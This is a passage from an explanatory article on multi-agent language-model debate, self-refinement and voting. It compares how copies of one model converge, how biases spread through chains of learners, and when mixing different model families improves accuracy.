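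The same proof covers a copy that reads only its own answers, which amounts to a self-refinement loop. The counting model and the theory that answers return to a default distribution both predict that average accuracy will not change when the language model starts from its own drafts. Their predictions differ for planted answers. Under the counting model, one planted wrong answer in the example would lower a lone copy's chance of being right from 3/5 to 3/6, and the average would stay at 50% however long the loop ran. Yang and colleagues found that planted answers lost their influence, so the counting model fits their loop poorly.

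The evidence from debates is closer to the prediction, though not in every test. Over five rounds, the average accuracy of individual copies of Qwen stayed at 80.2% in medicine and rose from 82.3% to 83.4% in common sense, but fell from 49.4% to 40.5% in formal logic. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) reports that debate overturned six of 152 initially correct majorities and corrected five of 48 initially wrong ones, so accuracy went from 76.0% to 75.5%. A neutral process would produce this result, but with so few changes, a modest gain or loss can't be ruled out.

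### How disagreement disappears

The counting model explains less well how quickly copies come to agree. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that one round of debate removes almost all disagreement, and that by the third round every wrong decision is unanimous. If three copies split two to one and each then picked an answer in those proportions, all three would agree only a third of the time. Real copies seem to follow the majority more strongly than that.

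If every copy adopts the majority answer, the debate returns the same result as a vote, as Estornell and Liu's argument suggests. Choi and colleagues tested a partial version of this, in which each copy adopted the previous round's majority answer 30% of the time. This raised Qwen's average after three rounds from 71.1% to 76.3%, close to the 76.9% for voting alone.

Iterated learning has a similar result. In the chains that return to the prior, each learner hears from one person. Smith (2009), in *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents*, simulated learners who hear from several people but must adopt a single language. In one simulation, learners chose between languages A and B, with a prior of 60% for A. Each learner heard three signals, and each signal had a 5% chance of being wrong. A took over the population if more than about 45% of people spoke it at the start, and otherwise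 B did. Because each signal is 95% reliable, a learner who hears two signals for A and one for B treats them as 19 to 1 evidence for A. Small majorities therefore grow, and the outcome depends on how many people spoke each language at the start.

*Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) predicts that a group of debating language models shifts abruptly to a collective bias once conformity passes a critical level. That level depends on the models' initial bias and the randomness of the debate.

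Checking also becomes harder once the copies stop disagreeing. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, a ballot based on verification corrected some decisions when it was held before the debate but had no effect when it was held afterwards. A developer who wants to check minority answers should therefore do so before the copies read one another's work.

### When arguments carry information

Debate can do better than voting if copies respond to good reasons and not just to the number of votes. In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculate debate's gain over voting from three kinds of question. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions, a vote gets 700 right, a minority of copies has the right answer to 100, and no copy has it for the other 200. If debate recovers 40 of the minority's right answers, finds the answer to four questions that no copy had right, and gets 21 wrong that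 the vote had right, it answers 23 more questions correctly than the vote. If it gets 50 of the vote's 700 wrong instead of 21, it answers six fewer correctly.

In one comparison at a matched budget, debate among four copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% accuracy, while a vote among 20 answers averaged 71.6%. For OLMo-3-7B, the averages were 60.1% with debate and 58.2% with voting. Most of Qwen's gain came from 60 questions about morality, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. Without those questions, debate led by only 0.8 points.

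A separate experiment gives better evidence that arguments matter. Zhao and colleagues took right and wrong arguments from earlier debates, removed every mention of an answer and matched their lengths. With both models and on both tests, the right argument moved the model further toward the right answer than the wrong one did. The smallest average difference was equivalent to multiplying the odds of the right answer by about seven. These models therefore did more than count answers, so the neutral result needn't hold for them.

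But being able to recognise a good argument doesn't guarantee that debate will improve accuracy. In OLMo's panels, a minority gave the right answer to between 3% and 6% of the questions in a set of competition maths problems, yet debate still lowered accuracy.

Other theories also require some signal that favours the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the neutral result with a 2025 theory by Hu and colleagues, in which debate can outperform voting under certain conditions, including a correct "seed" at the start. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that more varied first answers can improve the starting point without changing the average effect of later rounds. Confidence scores can make those rounds move answers toward the truth on average, but only if correct answers tend to have higher scores. *Learning from Self-Debate*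 (2026) argues that training can have a similar effect by making each model's private critique more accurate.

### Conversations that settle into a model's own style

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) points out that a debate on a question of opinion has no reference answer to converge on. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) studied how such debates develop, using seven models and 20 controversial topics. In each debate, one participant supported a proposal and the other opposed it for 20 turns. They converted every reply into a list of 384 numbers representing its content and style, then subtracted the average for the topic.

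Ko and Geiping found that when a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation moved toward a region typical of that model. The more convincing evidence is that repeated runs ended in similar regions and that the pattern remained when the participants had no assigned side. Their separation score, which was above 1 for every model, is weak evidence because the formula gives a score above 1 for any two sets of varied replies, and 2 for two identical sets. The models also had recognisable habits. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 often commented on the conversation itself.

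When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had talked to itself. The pull was often unequal. Claude Haiku moved only 27% of the way toward the regions where its partners usually ended, while its partners began to comment more on the conversation. GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way, the most of any model, but it appeared in only one of the 17 pairs.

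Anthropic's 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 describes a more extreme case, a "spiritual bliss" attractor. Ko and Geiping recount that more than 90% of conversations between copies of the model went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols with very little vocabulary. One proposed explanation is that each copy returned a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone, which would make this a case of bias amplification.

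These findings all concern style and stance, not accuracy. A model may pick up its partner's style and still give the same answer to a maths problem.

### Chains of learners with different priors

The unequal pull has a parallel in iterated learning. In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018) ran four simulations and an experiment on chains of learners with different priors. They found that a chain often doesn't settle at the average of its learners' priors, because the most strongly biased learners have a disproportionate influence.

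The earlier example with two hypotheses and signals that are right 90% of the time shows why. Suppose half the learners have no preference and the other half give A a prior of 99%. Their average prior for A is 74.5%, but if the learners appear in the chain at random, A's long-run share is about 85%. After a learner who held B, an unbiased learner adopts A 18% of the time and a biased one 92% of the time. After a learner who held A, a biased learner almost never adopts B. A's share exceeds the average prior because the unbiased learners learn from the biased ones, who are little affected by what they hear.

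Mixing models in a pipeline may not average out their biases. One model's strong bias could spread to the other models' outputs, especially if those models readily adopt what is in their input.

### Refining several samples

Developers can also combine voting with refinement. Bilal and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each maths problem, refined each one separately four times, and then took a vote. The table gives unweighted averages over five tests.

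| Model | Vote among eight | Eight refined solutions, then a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.2% | 25.7% |
| Ministral-8B | 22.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.0% | 44.6% |

The full method achieved these gains with 104 calls per problem, because each refinement took three calls, while the plain vote used only eight. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give voting the same amount of computation. They also tested the two Qwen models without the critique step, and about two thirds of the gain remained. Much of the benefit may therefore come from working longer on each solution, and a smaller part from finding faults.

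*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (Rance, Pizzati and colleagues, 2026) matched the number of attempts and studied 27 combinations of method, model and test. Within the first four steps, 53.8% of runs entered an attractor, which is a group of similar answers that the loop seldom leaves. Some attractors contained only wrong answers, even though other runs of the same model on the same question had found the right one.

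Choosing one of three models at random for each call was meant to help loops escape. On a set of olympiad problems, it lowered the share of *Self-Refine* runs caught in the first four steps from 57.1% for GPT OSS 120B alone to 33.4%. Across the methods tested, loops with mixed models also found right answers to 3.3 percentage points more problems than the same number of independent attempts by the same models.

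That figure counts a problem as solved if any version was right, even if the loop later abandoned it. The simple mixtures produced more right answers but also abandoned more of them, so the strongest model alone had the best final accuracy. A schedule that balanced mixing against use of the strongest model raised final accuracy by 2.2 and 2.3 points on two tests. Those gains were measured against a loop that used only the strongest model, not against a vote, so they don't show that mixing beats voting with the same amount of computation.

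### When different models help

A second model helps most when it makes mistakes on different questions from the first. Suppose nine models vote on yes-or-no questions and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 90% of the time. Suppose instead that their errors are independent except for a shared misconception that affects 20% of the questions. Each model is right 10% of the time on those questions and 85% on the rest, which still averages 70%. The majority is then right about 80% of the time, and adding more models with the same misconception would hardly help.

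If the nine models instead come from three families, each with a misconception about a different 20% of the questions, the vote is right about 89% of the time. The vote improves because two families can outvote the third on the questions it tends to get wrong, even though no individual model is more accurate.

Consistent with this, Rance and colleagues found that mixing models helped least when the models came from the same family, such as two sizes of GPT OSS, or had similar abilities. Zhao and colleagues obtained some variety from a single model by making small random changes to its weights. They then chose four variants that complemented one another on a set of practice questions. Debate among these variants scored about one to two points higher than debate among ordinary copies.

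Giving copies of one model different roles can change which knowledge they use, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks. It had mixed results in tests by Choi and colleagues. When copies of Qwen answered medical questions as a doctor, a psychologist and other specialists, two rounds of debate scored 84.2%, compared with 82.4% for a vote. On school maths, with roles such as mathematician and economist, debate scored 80.3%, compared with 93.7% for a vote.

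Models from different companies can still share errors if they were trained on much the same text. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) argues that models with similar designs or correlated training data reinforce one another's mistakes in a debate. This is plausible, and it is consistent with Pombal and colleagues' test of self-preference, in which a vote among five model families reduced the bias but did not remove it. The overlap probably varies by subject, since two models may make unrelated arithmetic errors but repeat the same popular myth.

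Before adding a second model, developers can use questions with known answers to measure how often both models are wrong on the same question. If each model is wrong on 30% of the questions and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 9%. If both are wrong on the same questions nearly 30% of the time, often with the same wrong answer, the second model adds almost nothing to a vote. In a debate, one model would seldom have a right answer that the other had missed.
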